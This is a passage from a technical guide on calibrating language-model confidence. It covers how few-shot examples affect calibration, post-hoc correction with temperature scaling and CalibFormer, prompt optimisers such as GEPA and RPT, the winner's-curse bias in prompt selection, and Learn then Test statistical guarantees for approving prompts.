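On Commonsense QA, the same calculation gives 0.232 with no examples and 0.310 with eight, so the overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy. Eight examples may still be the better choice, because an operator can correct overconfidence afterwards. Removing it would lower the score to 0.227 and keep the extra right answers. With no examples, the model gives fewer right answers, and correcting its confidence wouldn't change that.

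Examples don't always increase ECE at first. On news topics, a single example reduced the same model's ECE from 0.261 to 0.043 and raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.83.

In the later *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters on questions people had typed into a search engine. Adding examples lowered the ECE of token confidence for all five, from 0.422 to 0.266 on average. But the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is larger when the most confident answers are the most accurate, fell from 0.711 to 0.595. Xia and colleagues report that examples generally improved accuracy, which alone would increase this area, so confidence probably became worse at identifying errors. An operator who withholds doubtful answers might do better without the examples, despite the higher ECE.

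With newer models, the number of examples seems to matter less for calibration than for accuracy. Dhar and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini's ECE fell only slightly on average as they added examples. On one task, deciding when a model should call an external tool, ECE rose while accuracy stayed about the same. These experiments used at most about 20 examples, and only 5 to 8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one commercial model in the study. Current models can accept far longer prompts, but an operator who wants to use hundreds of examples will have to measure the effect.

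### Which examples

Varied examples work better than repeated ones. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with either different film reviews or copies of a single review. One version of the copies repeated both the review and its label, and the other repeated only the text and gave the label once.

| Prompt | Accuracy, length 2 | Accuracy, length 8 | ECE, length 2 | ECE, length 8 |
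|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 0.877 | 0.954 | 0.132 | 0.064 |
| One example repeated with its label | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.155 | 0.111 |
| One text repeated, label given once | 0.668 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.219 |

The baseline prompt, with one example, gave an accuracy of 0.740 and an ECE of 0.098. Using eight different examples improved both measures. Eight copies of one labelled example improved accuracy but made ECE slightly worse, and repeating the example's text without its label made both worse. A longer prompt is therefore not enough to improve both measures, and near-duplicates in the example set probably waste space.

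It also helps to choose examples that resemble the query. A service can do this by storing a pool of scored questions and retrieving the closest ones for each query. In Dhar and colleagues' tests, all four models had a lower mean ECE with similar examples than with random ones. It fell from 0.257 to 0.183 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.122 to 0.102 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Phi-4-mini improved most on tasks with many labels. When it had to choose among 47 tools, its ECE fell from 0.230 to 0.094, perhaps because similar examples show the few labels that are plausible for that query. Similar examples made calibration worse on some other tasks, such as recognising counterfactual statements in product reviews.

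When the system retrieves examples, the text before the query changes from one user to the next, so the operator should treat the retrieval rule and the example pool as parts of the candidate prompt and keep both fixed during testing.

Wrong or inconsistent labels make the model less certain in a way that more examples won't fix. Suppose the examples fit two different rules, and the rules give opposite answers to a new query. The model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and one more example that distinguishes the rules would settle the matter. Now suppose the rule is clear, but the examples give contradictory labels to queries of this kind. The model is again split 50–50, and further examples of the same quality leave it there. If $\phi$ is the rule, $x$ the query, $y$ the answer and $D$ the set of examples, information theory separates the two cases:

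$$H(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{I(y;\phi \mid x, D)}_{\text{ignorance of the rule}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[H(y \mid x, \phi)\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity in the data}}.$$

The left side is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit in both cases. All of it comes from ignorance in the first case and from ambiguity in the second.

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, tried to estimate the ambiguity term from a model's activations. They flipped a growing share of the example labels and checked whether their estimate grew too. On multiple-choice questions about word meanings, the estimate's rank correlation with the share of flipped labels was 0.80 in LLaMA2-70B and 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The ordinary entropy of the output did almost as well, at 0.73 and 0.74.

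The separation of ambiguity from ignorance was also incomplete. Rewording the queries and inserting odd characters should increase only the model's ignorance, but Qwen's estimate of ambiguity still had a correlation of 0.29 with the strength of the changes. An operator without access to activations loses little by instead having a second person label the candidate examples and dropping those on which the two people disagree. The same sensitivity to labels makes wrong or hostile examples dangerous if a live service adds examples automatically.

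### Examples that show reasoning, confidence or abstention

An example can include the reasoning that leads to its answer. Zhang and colleagues included reasoning in their Commonsense QA examples, so the overconfidence in the earlier table may come from the reasoning as well as from the number of examples. One question was what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do, and the right option was "analyse". LLaMA-30B wrote that such a person could not hear news, because they were blind, but could go somewhere to see things, and then chose "go somewhere" with a token confidence of 0.97. The smallest model, LLaMA-7B, made the same mistake with a confidence of 0.50.

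A likely reason is that the model computes token confidence after writing its reasoning. Once it has argued for an option, it tends to give that option a high probability, even if the argument is unsound. Stated confidence can behave differently. Zhou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence. If the examples show reasoning, the operator should therefore test token confidence and stated confidence separately.

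Examples can also show the model how to state its confidence, but the benefit is uncertain. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used Brier scores to compare stated confidence with and without three examples.

| Model | Trivia, no examples | Trivia, three examples | School mathematics, no examples | School mathematics, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.0444 | 0.0423 |
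| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.0455 | 0.0429 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

The examples improved the mathematics scores by 4% to 6% and worsened all three trivia scores, by 11% for Qwen3-8B.

The confidence scores in the examples matter too. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models' stated confidence matched their token confidence more closely when the scores in the examples were close but not identical than when they were identical, though a closer match doesn't guarantee better calibration. When the examples led a model to give almost the same score every time, its stated confidence could no longer distinguish one answer from another. An operator could measure how often the model gets each type of question right and use that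 rate as the score in the example.

Examples that end in "I don't know" are harder to design, because the operator wants the model to learn when to abstain, but it may learn only that abstaining is common. GPT-3 tends to repeat answers from its examples, which suggests that this could happen. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that models had already answered without it. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then chose "Unknown" 38.6% of the time and its accuracy over all questions fell from 76.5% to 54.1%, so more than half of the abstentions probably replaced right answers. In other tests it hardly used the option. The experiment changed the answer options and not the examples, so it is only indirect evidence that examples can cause too much abstention.

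Examples that combine abstention with reasoning need particular care. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that getting models to reason more made them more accurate but worse at abstaining.

It makes sense to start with abstaining examples in which the question itself shows the problem, such as a missing date or a false premise. The model may be able to answer a question that seems obscure to the operator, and an example that declines such a question encourages the model to decline questions it can answer. Each abstaining example should also have a similar but answerable counterpart. To check whether the examples help the model distinguish the two, the operator can compare abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions with and without the examples. If both rates rise by the same amount, the examples have made the model decline more without making it more selective.

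### Why examples change confidence

There are three main explanations, and more than one may be true.

The first is that the model infers the task. In this account, it starts with many possible rules, gives more weight to those that fit the examples, and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

Confidence rises as the examples rule out alternatives. This fits the finding that different examples help more than copies, and that surprising labels shift predictions further. Evidence also comes from the models' activations. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, produce activations that summarize the task. In a review of earlier work, Chung and colleagues report that adding this summary to a model's activations can change its predictions even when the prompt contains no examples. In their own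 tests, each new example changed the summary less than the last, as one would expect if the model were settling on a rule.

The second explanation is that the model copies from the examples. Researchers have found attention heads that detect an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and repeat what followed it. A model that relies on these heads would be more confident in any answer that appears in the examples, whether or not it suits the query.

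A model that prefers the more frequent label could be copying it or reasonably inferring that it is common. After three positive examples and one negative, the standard Bayesian estimate, starting from no opinion about how common positive reviews are, is $(3+1)/(4+2) \approx 67\%$ positive, regardless of the examples' order. But GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative when the negative example came last, which copying the latest label could explain and ideal inference from independent examples could not. Simple copying doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 avoids the latest label, however. Chung and colleagues also cite experiments in which the heads that summarise the task contributed more to larger models' performance than the copying heads did. Copying may therefore matter less in current models than it did in GPT-3.

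The third explanation is that examples show the model the expected form of the answer. Without them, a model may spread its probability over many ways of starting a reply. Zhang and colleagues' measurements for news topics support this. With no examples, LLaMA-30B's prediction had an entropy of 3.92, far above the maximum for four labels (2 bits, or 1.39 nats), so the model was giving much of its probability to words that weren't labels. One example cut the entropy to 0.65 and raised mean confidence from 0.21 to 0.82. Eight examples raised confidence only slightly further, to 0.87. This agrees with Kim and Kang's results for instructions to give only a short answer.

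Operators can check which effect dominates in their own service. If just reordering the examples changes the model's confidence a lot, the model isn't simply inferring a rule. If an instruction that lists the permitted answers raises confidence as much as the examples do, format is probably the main cause, and the higher confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

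Even well-chosen examples usually leave some miscalibration, which the operator can reduce outside the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling. It divides the logarithm of each label's probability by a number $T$, the temperature, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If there are two labels and $T = 2$, temperature scaling changes a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81. The operator chooses the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the true labels of a set of scored queries. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable. But because it uses the same $T$ for every query, it can't correct a model that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

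Scaling-binning is more flexible. It fits a scaling function to the scored answers, then sorts the results into equal-sized groups (ten by default) and replaces each confidence with the average scaled value in its group. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-2-7B with one example in the prompt, and fitted each correction to that exact prompt.

| Task | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, scaling-binning |
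|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| Does a text support a claim? (three labels) | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.088 |
| Does a text support a claim? (two labels) | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| News topics | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.019 |

Temperature scaling left large errors on two tasks and made a third slightly worse. Scaling-binning did much better on three of the four, but with eight examples it lowered ECE on the two-label version of the claims task only from 0.120 to 0.117. A very low ECE after binning can also just mean that every answer has a confidence close to the average accuracy, as under prompt B in the earlier example.

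More recent results are kinder to temperature scaling. Dhar and colleagues fitted the temperature to the few-shot examples themselves, so they needed no other scored data. As the model reads the prompt, it computes a probability for each example's label before reaching that label. A prompt with eight examples therefore contains eight scored predictions. Suppose there are two labels, and the model had 95% confidence in each of the eight predictions but got only six right. The best temperature is the one that turns 0.95 into 0.75:

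$$T = \frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{\ln(0.75/0.25)} \approx 2.68.$$

A new query with a confidence of 0.80 would then get 0.63. However, eight predictions are very little evidence, because six right out of eight is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 97%.

To make better use of such short records, Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer, a small network that takes the model's confidence and successes on the examples and predicts whether the model's next answer will be right. They trained it on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks. The table shows mean smoothed ECE with randomly chosen examples. They tested the first three models in the table on eight tasks and Gemini on four.

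| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Dhar and colleagues' averages, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.07 to 0.09, close to what it left on the easier tasks in the older study. The improvement looks larger in the newer study mainly because its models started out more overconfident, and a single temperature can fix that kind of error.

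Predictions made early in the prompt don't reliably indicate the final one, because the model has seen few examples by then. For Gemini, Dhar and colleagues lowered mean ECE to 0.067 by instead having the model predict each example's label from about half of the others, which takes extra calls. Subtracting an estimated label bias, as in contextual calibration, raised Phi-4-mini's mean ECE from 0.257 to 0.278, so it cannot replace a correction aimed at confidence.

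CalibFormer works only for classification, needs label probabilities or many repeated samples to estimate them, and has no theoretical guarantee. It can also slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On the product-review task with similar examples, Qwen3.5-9B's ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

### A procedure for choosing and recalibrating

An operator can combine these findings as follows.

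1. Split the scored questions into four separate sets: a pool of possible examples, a set for comparing prompts, a set for fitting the correction, and a validation set for the final test. Using an example as a test question would make the prompt look better than it is.
2. Remove near-duplicates and examples with disputed labels from the pool. Write every answer in the exact format the service needs, and keep the mix of labels close to that of real queries.
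3. Compare prompts with 0, 1, 4, 8 and 16 examples. Draw several random sets of each size and try at least two orders of each set, because a single draw can be unusually good or bad. If the service can retrieve examples, include similar ones as another option.
4. Add reasoning, stated confidence or abstaining examples one at a time, so that the effect of each is clear.
5. Choose by the loss that matters to the service, and look at accuracy, coverage and AUROC alongside it. Don't choose by ECE alone. If two prompts perform about equally well, prefer the one whose results change less with the order of the examples.
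6. Fix the examples and their order, then fit the correction. With a few hundred scored answers, start with temperature scaling. With thousands, try scaling-binning as well. For stated confidence with only a few possible values, replace each value with the accuracy observed at that value.
7. Check the corrected confidence on questions that played no part in fitting it, then set the threshold for withholding answers. After any change to the examples, their order or the model, fit the correction and the threshold again.

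## Searching for better-calibrated prompts

A prompt optimiser is software that searches for a good prompt. It uses one language model to rewrite another's prompt, tests each version on scored queries, and keeps the versions that do well. It can optimise for calibration as well as accuracy, but the score it reports for the best prompt usually overstates how well that prompt performs.

### How an optimiser works

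*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical prompt optimiser. The operator supplies a starting prompt and splits the scored queries into a feedback set and a selection set. The optimiser then repeats four steps until its budget of model calls runs out.

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of those kept so far.
2. Run it on a small batch of feedback queries, and record the outputs, the scores and any written comments, such as error messages.
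3. Show these records to a second language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If it beats the old one, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

In step 1, GEPA favours prompts that get the top score on many individual queries, even if their average isn't the best. A prompt that solves a few hard queries can therefore stay in the pool long enough for later revisions to build on it. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

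This loop can account for calibration in the feedback in step 3, in the selection score, or both. The feedback might note, for example, that the model was 99% sure of a wrong answer. If calibration appears only in the feedback, the optimiser may write a well-calibrated prompt and then discard it for one that is slightly more accurate.

A score that includes confidence doesn't necessarily reward calibration. GEPA's *Confidence-Aware Prompt Optimization for LLM Classification* (2026) describes a scoring variant that gives 0 to every wrong answer and $0.3 + 0.7p/0.99$, capped at 1, to a right answer with token confidence $p$. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is $q(0.3 + 0.7p/0.99)$, which rises with $p$ however small $q$ is. The expected Brier score, by contrast, is best when $p = q$.

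In a test with one random seed, this variant raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 85.8% to 87.9% on news topics and from 58.4% to 60.2% on emotions, compared with ordinary GEPA. It made no difference on film reviews. The distribution of confidence barely changed, and on emotions the share of wrong answers with at least 99% confidence rose from 71.5% to 76.5%. The variant can therefore find more accurate prompts, but it doesn't improve calibration.

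### Reflective Prompt Tuning

*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration both to revise prompts and to choose the final one. Its method, RPT, runs each prompt on the entire optimisation set instead of a small batch. A critic model writes up to three diagnoses of each wrong answer, including whether its stated confidence was appropriate. Software groups the diagnoses into recurring faults and reports them with the accuracy, mean confidence and Brier score. The optimiser model revises the prompt using this report and all earlier ones. RPT chooses the final prompt using a score that combines task performance and the Brier score on a separate development set.

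They compared RPT with a version of GEPA that receives confidence feedback but still selects prompts mainly on task performance. GPT-4.1 answered the questions, and four other models each served as the optimiser in separate runs. The test sets were HotPotQA (500 questions that require combining several passages), LiveBench-Math (122 questions) and Formula (200 questions on financial calculations). Each cell gives the task score in per cent, then the Brier score.

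| Method and optimiser | HotPotQA | LiveBench-Math | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, starting prompt | 57.6 / 0.410 | 40.1 / 0.543 | 73.5 / 0.262 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 / 0.296 | 42.2 / 0.519 | 75.5 / 0.246 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.6 / 0.309 | 40.1 / 0.543 | 72.5 / 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 / 0.306 | 46.9 / 0.475 | 74.5 / 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.4 / 0.325 | 45.6 / 0.484 | 74.5 / 0.255 |
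| RPT, starting prompt | 55.5 / 0.438 | 58.1 / 0.347 | 72.3 / 0.272 |
| GPT-5 | 68.4 / 0.241 | 70.5 / 0.174 | 84.0 / 0.129 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.2 / 0.309 | 65.6 / 0.287 | 74.0 / 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 / 0.326 | 70.4 / 0.244 | 74.0 / 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.6 / 0.346 | 64.9 / 0.311 | 73.5 / 0.262 |

RPT improved both measures in all 12 cases, and GEPA did so in ten. GEPA's two exceptions both involved GPT-5 mini. Neither measure changed on LiveBench-Math, probably because the search found nothing better than the starting prompt. Accuracy on Formula fell by one percentage point, or two questions out of 200. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that confidence feedback distracts a weaker optimiser.

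Their results for GEPA without confidence feedback give this some support. With GPT-5 mini, it reached 46.9% on LiveBench-Math, against 40.1% with the feedback. Across all 12 cases, however, the final task score was higher with feedback in six, lower in five and the same in one. Four of the six gains were on HotPotQA, where the version with feedback also started from a prompt that scored 11 points higher. So these results don't show that confidence feedback helps or harms task performance in general.

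RPT's lead over GEPA is also hard to interpret. On LiveBench-Math, RPT's starting prompt already scored higher than any prompt GEPA found. On HotPotQA, GEPA did better on both measures with either Gemini model.

Much of the improvement in Brier scores came from the model answering more questions correctly. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer has a Brier score equal to its error rate. RPT's starting prompt on HotPotQA was close to this, with an error rate of 0.445 and a Brier score of 0.438. With GPT-5 as optimiser, the error rate fell by 0.129 and the Brier score by 0.197. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have occurred even if the model had remained almost certain of every answer. On Formula, the share was about four-fifths. The final Brier score on HotPotQA, 0.241, was still worse than the 0.216 the model would have got by stating its average accuracy,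 68.4%, as its confidence in every answer.

The HotPotQA prompt that RPT produced with GPT-5 includes a confidence scale. It tells the model to state 0.85 if exactly one clear passage answers the question, about 0.55 if the answer has several possible forms, about 0.35 if the support is partial, and 0.25 or less if the support is weak. The scale ties the number to something the model can check in the text, unlike a general request for caution. Operators could write a similar scale by hand.

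### Selecting examples by the first token

An optimiser can also search over few-shot examples. In classification, the first token of the reply often determines the label, so its probabilities show how sure the model is. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, use them to choose examples. For an example with label $y$, their measure is

$$U = \log_{10}\bigl(H\,(1-\pi_y)^2 + 10^{-8}\bigr),$$

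where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of the 50 most probable first tokens (after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1) and $\pi_y$ is the share of the labelled data with label $y$. The method runs the labelled data through a prompt with random examples, discards whatever the model gets wrong, and keeps the examples with the lowest $U$, typically four to eight of them.

Chen and colleagues intend the factor $(1-\pi_y)^2$ to stop frequent labels from crowding out rare ones, but choosing the examples with the lowest $U$ gives frequent labels an advantage. With an entropy of 0.5 bits, an example whose label makes up 60% of the data has $U \approx -1.10$, and one whose label makes up 5% has $U \approx -0.35$, so the method would choose the first. An operator who uses it should fix the number of examples per label, since a model may favour labels that are frequent in the prompt.

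On six classification tasks, the chosen examples gave Qwen2.5-7B an average accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 72.1% for random examples and 70.5% for those with the highest $U$. The largest gain over random examples was on CB, with three more correct answers on only 56 test questions. Without CB, the average gain falls from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points. Llama-3-8B gained 0.9 points, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.1.

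The full framework, UCPOF, reached 78.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because it also retrieves similar labelled examples for queries with a high $U$ and asks the model again. It beat a system that retrieves for every query (72.3%), but nearly all of that lead came from CB, where constant retrieval did very badly. On the other five tasks, the two were almost level, at 77.3% and 77.2%. With Llama-3-8B, UCPOF scored 76.0%, below the 77.2% average for constant retrieval. Chen and colleagues report that UCPOF won because they give constant retrieval's average as 73.8%, which doesn't match the six results they list.

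The reported ECE and Brier scores are also lower, but that comparison only tests the effect of including $\pi_y$ in the measure, not whether the chosen examples produce better calibration than random ones.

### Why the winner's score is too good

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true error rate of 10%, and the operator tests each on its own 500 queries. By chance, some will have fewer errors than others. The standard deviation of each measured error rate is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/500} \approx 1.34$ percentage points, and the lowest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The best prompt will therefore show an error rate of about

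$$10\% - 1.87 \times 1.34\% \approx 7.5\%,$$

although it is no better than the rest. With 100 prompts the figure would be about 6.6%. Using 2,000 queries per prompt instead of 500 would halve the bias and bring the figure for 20 prompts to about 8.7%.

In practice, operators usually test all the prompts on the same queries, and similar prompts tend to fail on the same ones. This reduces the bias, because only differences between prompts can decide which one wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. If all the prompts are equally good, and any two of them differ in correctness on a share $d$ of the $n$ queries, their formula gives an average bias of

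$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values (1.87 for 20 prompts). For the example above, this gives:

| Queries on which two prompts differ | Error rate the winner shows |
|---|---|
| 18% (unrelated errors) | 7.5% |
| 9% | 8.2% |
| 4% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 9.4% |

Shared queries don't make the score precise, however. If the 500 queries happen to be easy, every prompt will look better than it is.

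The bias is also smaller when some prompts are truly better than others, because luck then has less effect on which prompt wins. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, tested 64 prompts on the same 64 queries with two models. For one model, the prompts' true error rates ranged from 9% to 37%. The winner's error rate on new queries averaged 2.3 percentage points above its measured rate for that model and 2.8 points above it for the other. The general upper limit on the average bias, $\sqrt{\ln M/(2n)}$ for $M$ prompts and $n$ queries, was 18 points.

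### Editing against the same queries

Optimisers add to the bias by reusing the selection set. Each revision has to beat the previous best score, which may be inflated by luck, so the prompts that are kept tend to be lucky as well as good. Li and Long prove that the $\ln M$ terms of successive rounds add up. Ten rounds that each choose among four revisions therefore have the same upper limit on the bias as a single choice among $4^{10}$ prompts, or about a million. With 500 queries, the limit rises from 3.7 points for one round to 11.8 for ten. This assumes that the optimiser uses no information from those queries except which revision scored best. If it also uses the model's mistakes on them, the limit can be higher.

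Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates a prompt's score by having small Qwen models revise their own instructions, keeping any revision that scored better. When the same 16 queries were reused to score revisions, the final prompt's score on them exceeded its accuracy on 600 other queries by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 scoring queries, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The models took their examples of mistakes from a separate set, so the inflation came from selection alone. It rose mainly in the early rounds, perhaps because a prompt that scores well by luck is hard to replace.

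They found the same problem with GEPA. The table shows the average improvement over the starting prompt, in percentage points, when GEPA used 16 selection queries.

| Task | Improvement on the selection set | Improvement on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking requests (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection queries, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a revision, including significance tests, but over whole runs these produced no better prompts than accepting any improvement. A search can still find a better prompt when its score is inflated, as it did on TREC, where the real gain was large.

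A small reported gain from prompt search may be entirely luck. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated that the best of nine equally good prompts would appear 2.6 points better than the starting prompt by chance on 100 HotPotQA queries. The prompt optimizer GEPA's reported gain was smaller, at 1.3 points. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA's gain of 6.0 points was larger than chance would usually produce, and the gain on new questions was 4.4 points.

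### Separating the search from the test

The operator should use one group of queries to build the list of candidate prompts and another to test them. The search group includes the feedback and selection sets, along with any queries that the operator uses as examples or reads while editing by hand. The validation set must stay out of the search entirely. Near-duplicate queries and queries from the same conversation should go in the same group so that the optimiser can't indirectly fit the validation set.

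The operator fixes the list of candidates before opening the validation set. Each entry should specify the system prompt, the examples and their order, the model version, how confidence is read and corrected, if at all, and the threshold for withholding answers. Trying ten thresholds on each of 20 prompts therefore creates 200 candidates. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, note that any search method can supply the list, because the later statistical test treats it as given. The operator can therefore search as extensively as the budget allows.

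If the list contains one prompt, its average loss on the validation set is an unbiased estimate of its risk. If it contains several, picking the one with the best validation score reintroduces bias, so a guarantee has to correct for the number of candidates tested. To estimate only how much better the winner is, the operator can choose it on one half of the data and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method on prompts that classify toxic text in several languages. The best prompt in the optimiser's archive had seemed 0.021 better in balanced accuracy than the prompt the optimiser returned, but the advantage disappeared when estimated this way (−0.001).

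Even a small set of queries not used in the search can reveal a badly inflated score. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current prompts on 64 new queries, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred queries. If the operator revises a prompt after seeing its validation results, those queries become part of the search, and the revised prompt needs a new validation set.

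## Testing candidate prompts with a statistical guarantee

After fixing the list of candidate prompts, the operator can use the validation set to run Learn then Test, which identifies candidates whose risk is very probably below a limit. Several prompts may pass, or none.

### From observed losses to approved prompts

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the procedure in *Learn then Test* (2021) for adjustable settings of any trained model, such as the threshold at which an image classifier reports an object. A prompt is another such setting. The operator chooses a risk limit $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, then takes four steps.

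1. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that its true risk is above $\alpha$. The data will have to refute this pessimistic claim.
2. Run the candidate on the $n$ validation queries and convert its average loss $\hat R$ into a p-value.
3. Set a cutoff for the p-values that allows for the number of candidates.
4. Approve every candidate whose p-value is at or below the cutoff.

A small p-value means that such a low average loss would be unlikely if the risk were above the limit. For a prompt that breaks the limit, the chance of a p-value of $u$ or less is at most $u$. An operator who tests one such prompt with a cutoff of 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of approving it.

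For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In the form that *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives, it is

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat R)^2} \quad \text{if } \hat R < \alpha,$$

and 1 otherwise. The formula assumes that the validation queries are independent draws from the same source as the queries in deployment, but it assumes nothing about the model.

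The cutoff has to be lower when there are many candidates, because each test is another chance to approve a bad prompt. If all $K$ candidates break the limit and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false approval can be as high as $1-(1-\delta)^K$ (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*). For 20 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by $K$, so each bad prompt passes with probability at most $\delta/K$, and the chance of approving any bad prompt is at most $\delta$. This bound holds even when the tests are dependent, as they are when every candidate answers the same queries.

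Suppose the operator has 20 candidate prompts and wants an error rate of at most 10% with a failure probability of 5%. The Bonferroni cutoff is $0.05/20 = 0.0025$.

| Validation queries | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$ | Fails |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | $e^{-7.2} \approx 0.00075$ | Passes |
| 1,200 | 0.05 | $e^{-6} \approx 0.00248$ | Just passes |

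On 1,000 queries, a candidate can make at most 45 mistakes and still pass, so half the permitted error rate is still slightly too high. This limit is lower when the operator tests more candidates. It would be 61 mistakes with one candidate and 35 with 200.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the validation set, every approved prompt has a true risk of at most $\alpha$. If many operators followed the procedure with $\delta = 0.05$, at most one in twenty would approve a prompt that breaks the limit. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that the guarantee doesn't mean the chosen setting is the best one, never fails, or works equally well under all conditions. A prompt with a certified error rate of 10% could still be wrong on half the questions about one rare topic.

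### Using a sharper test

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to compute but wasteful when the observed risk is low. It treats every loss as if it could vary as much as a coin toss, whereas an error that occurs 5% of the time varies much less. If the loss is 0 or 1, the operator can calculate the exact chance of so few errors from the binomial distribution. For other losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, the smaller of two bounds:

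$$p = \min\Bigl(e^{-n\,h(\hat R,\alpha)},\; e \cdot \Pr\bigl[\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R\rceil\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ and $\hat R$ is below $\alpha$. The second bound is the binomial probability multiplied by $e \approx 2.72$.

The candidate that failed with 50 errors in 1,000 queries has a Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ instead of 0.0067. The next table shows the largest number of errors a candidate can make on 1,000 queries and still pass, with the same 10% limit and 5% failure probability.

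| Test | One candidate | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 61 | 45 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 80 | 71 |
| Exact binomial | 84 | 73 |

With 20 candidates, a prompt with a true error rate of 5% would pass the Hoeffding test only about a quarter of the time but would almost always pass the exact test. Both guarantees are equally valid, so there is little reason to use plain Hoeffding except for quick calculations. The operator should choose the test before seeing the results, since trying several tests and keeping the most favourable result adds another round of selection.

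### Testing in a fixed order

If the operator tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, they do not have to divide $\delta$ among them. Each candidate gets the full cutoff of 0.05, but the operator stops at the first failure and approves only the prompts that passed before it.

This is valid because the operator can't approve any prompt whose true risk is above the limit without approving the first such prompt in the order. The chance of approving that one is at most $\delta$, so the chance of approving at least one such prompt is also at most $\delta$.

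Here is an invented example with five candidates, 1,000 queries and Hoeffding p-values.

| Order | Observed error rate | p-value | Fixed order, cutoff 0.05 | Bonferroni, cutoff 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.0024 | Approved | Approved |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.0067 | Approved | Approved |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.041 | Approved | Not approved |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.165 | Not approved; stop | Not approved |
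| 5 | 0.040 | 0.00075 | Never tested | Approved |

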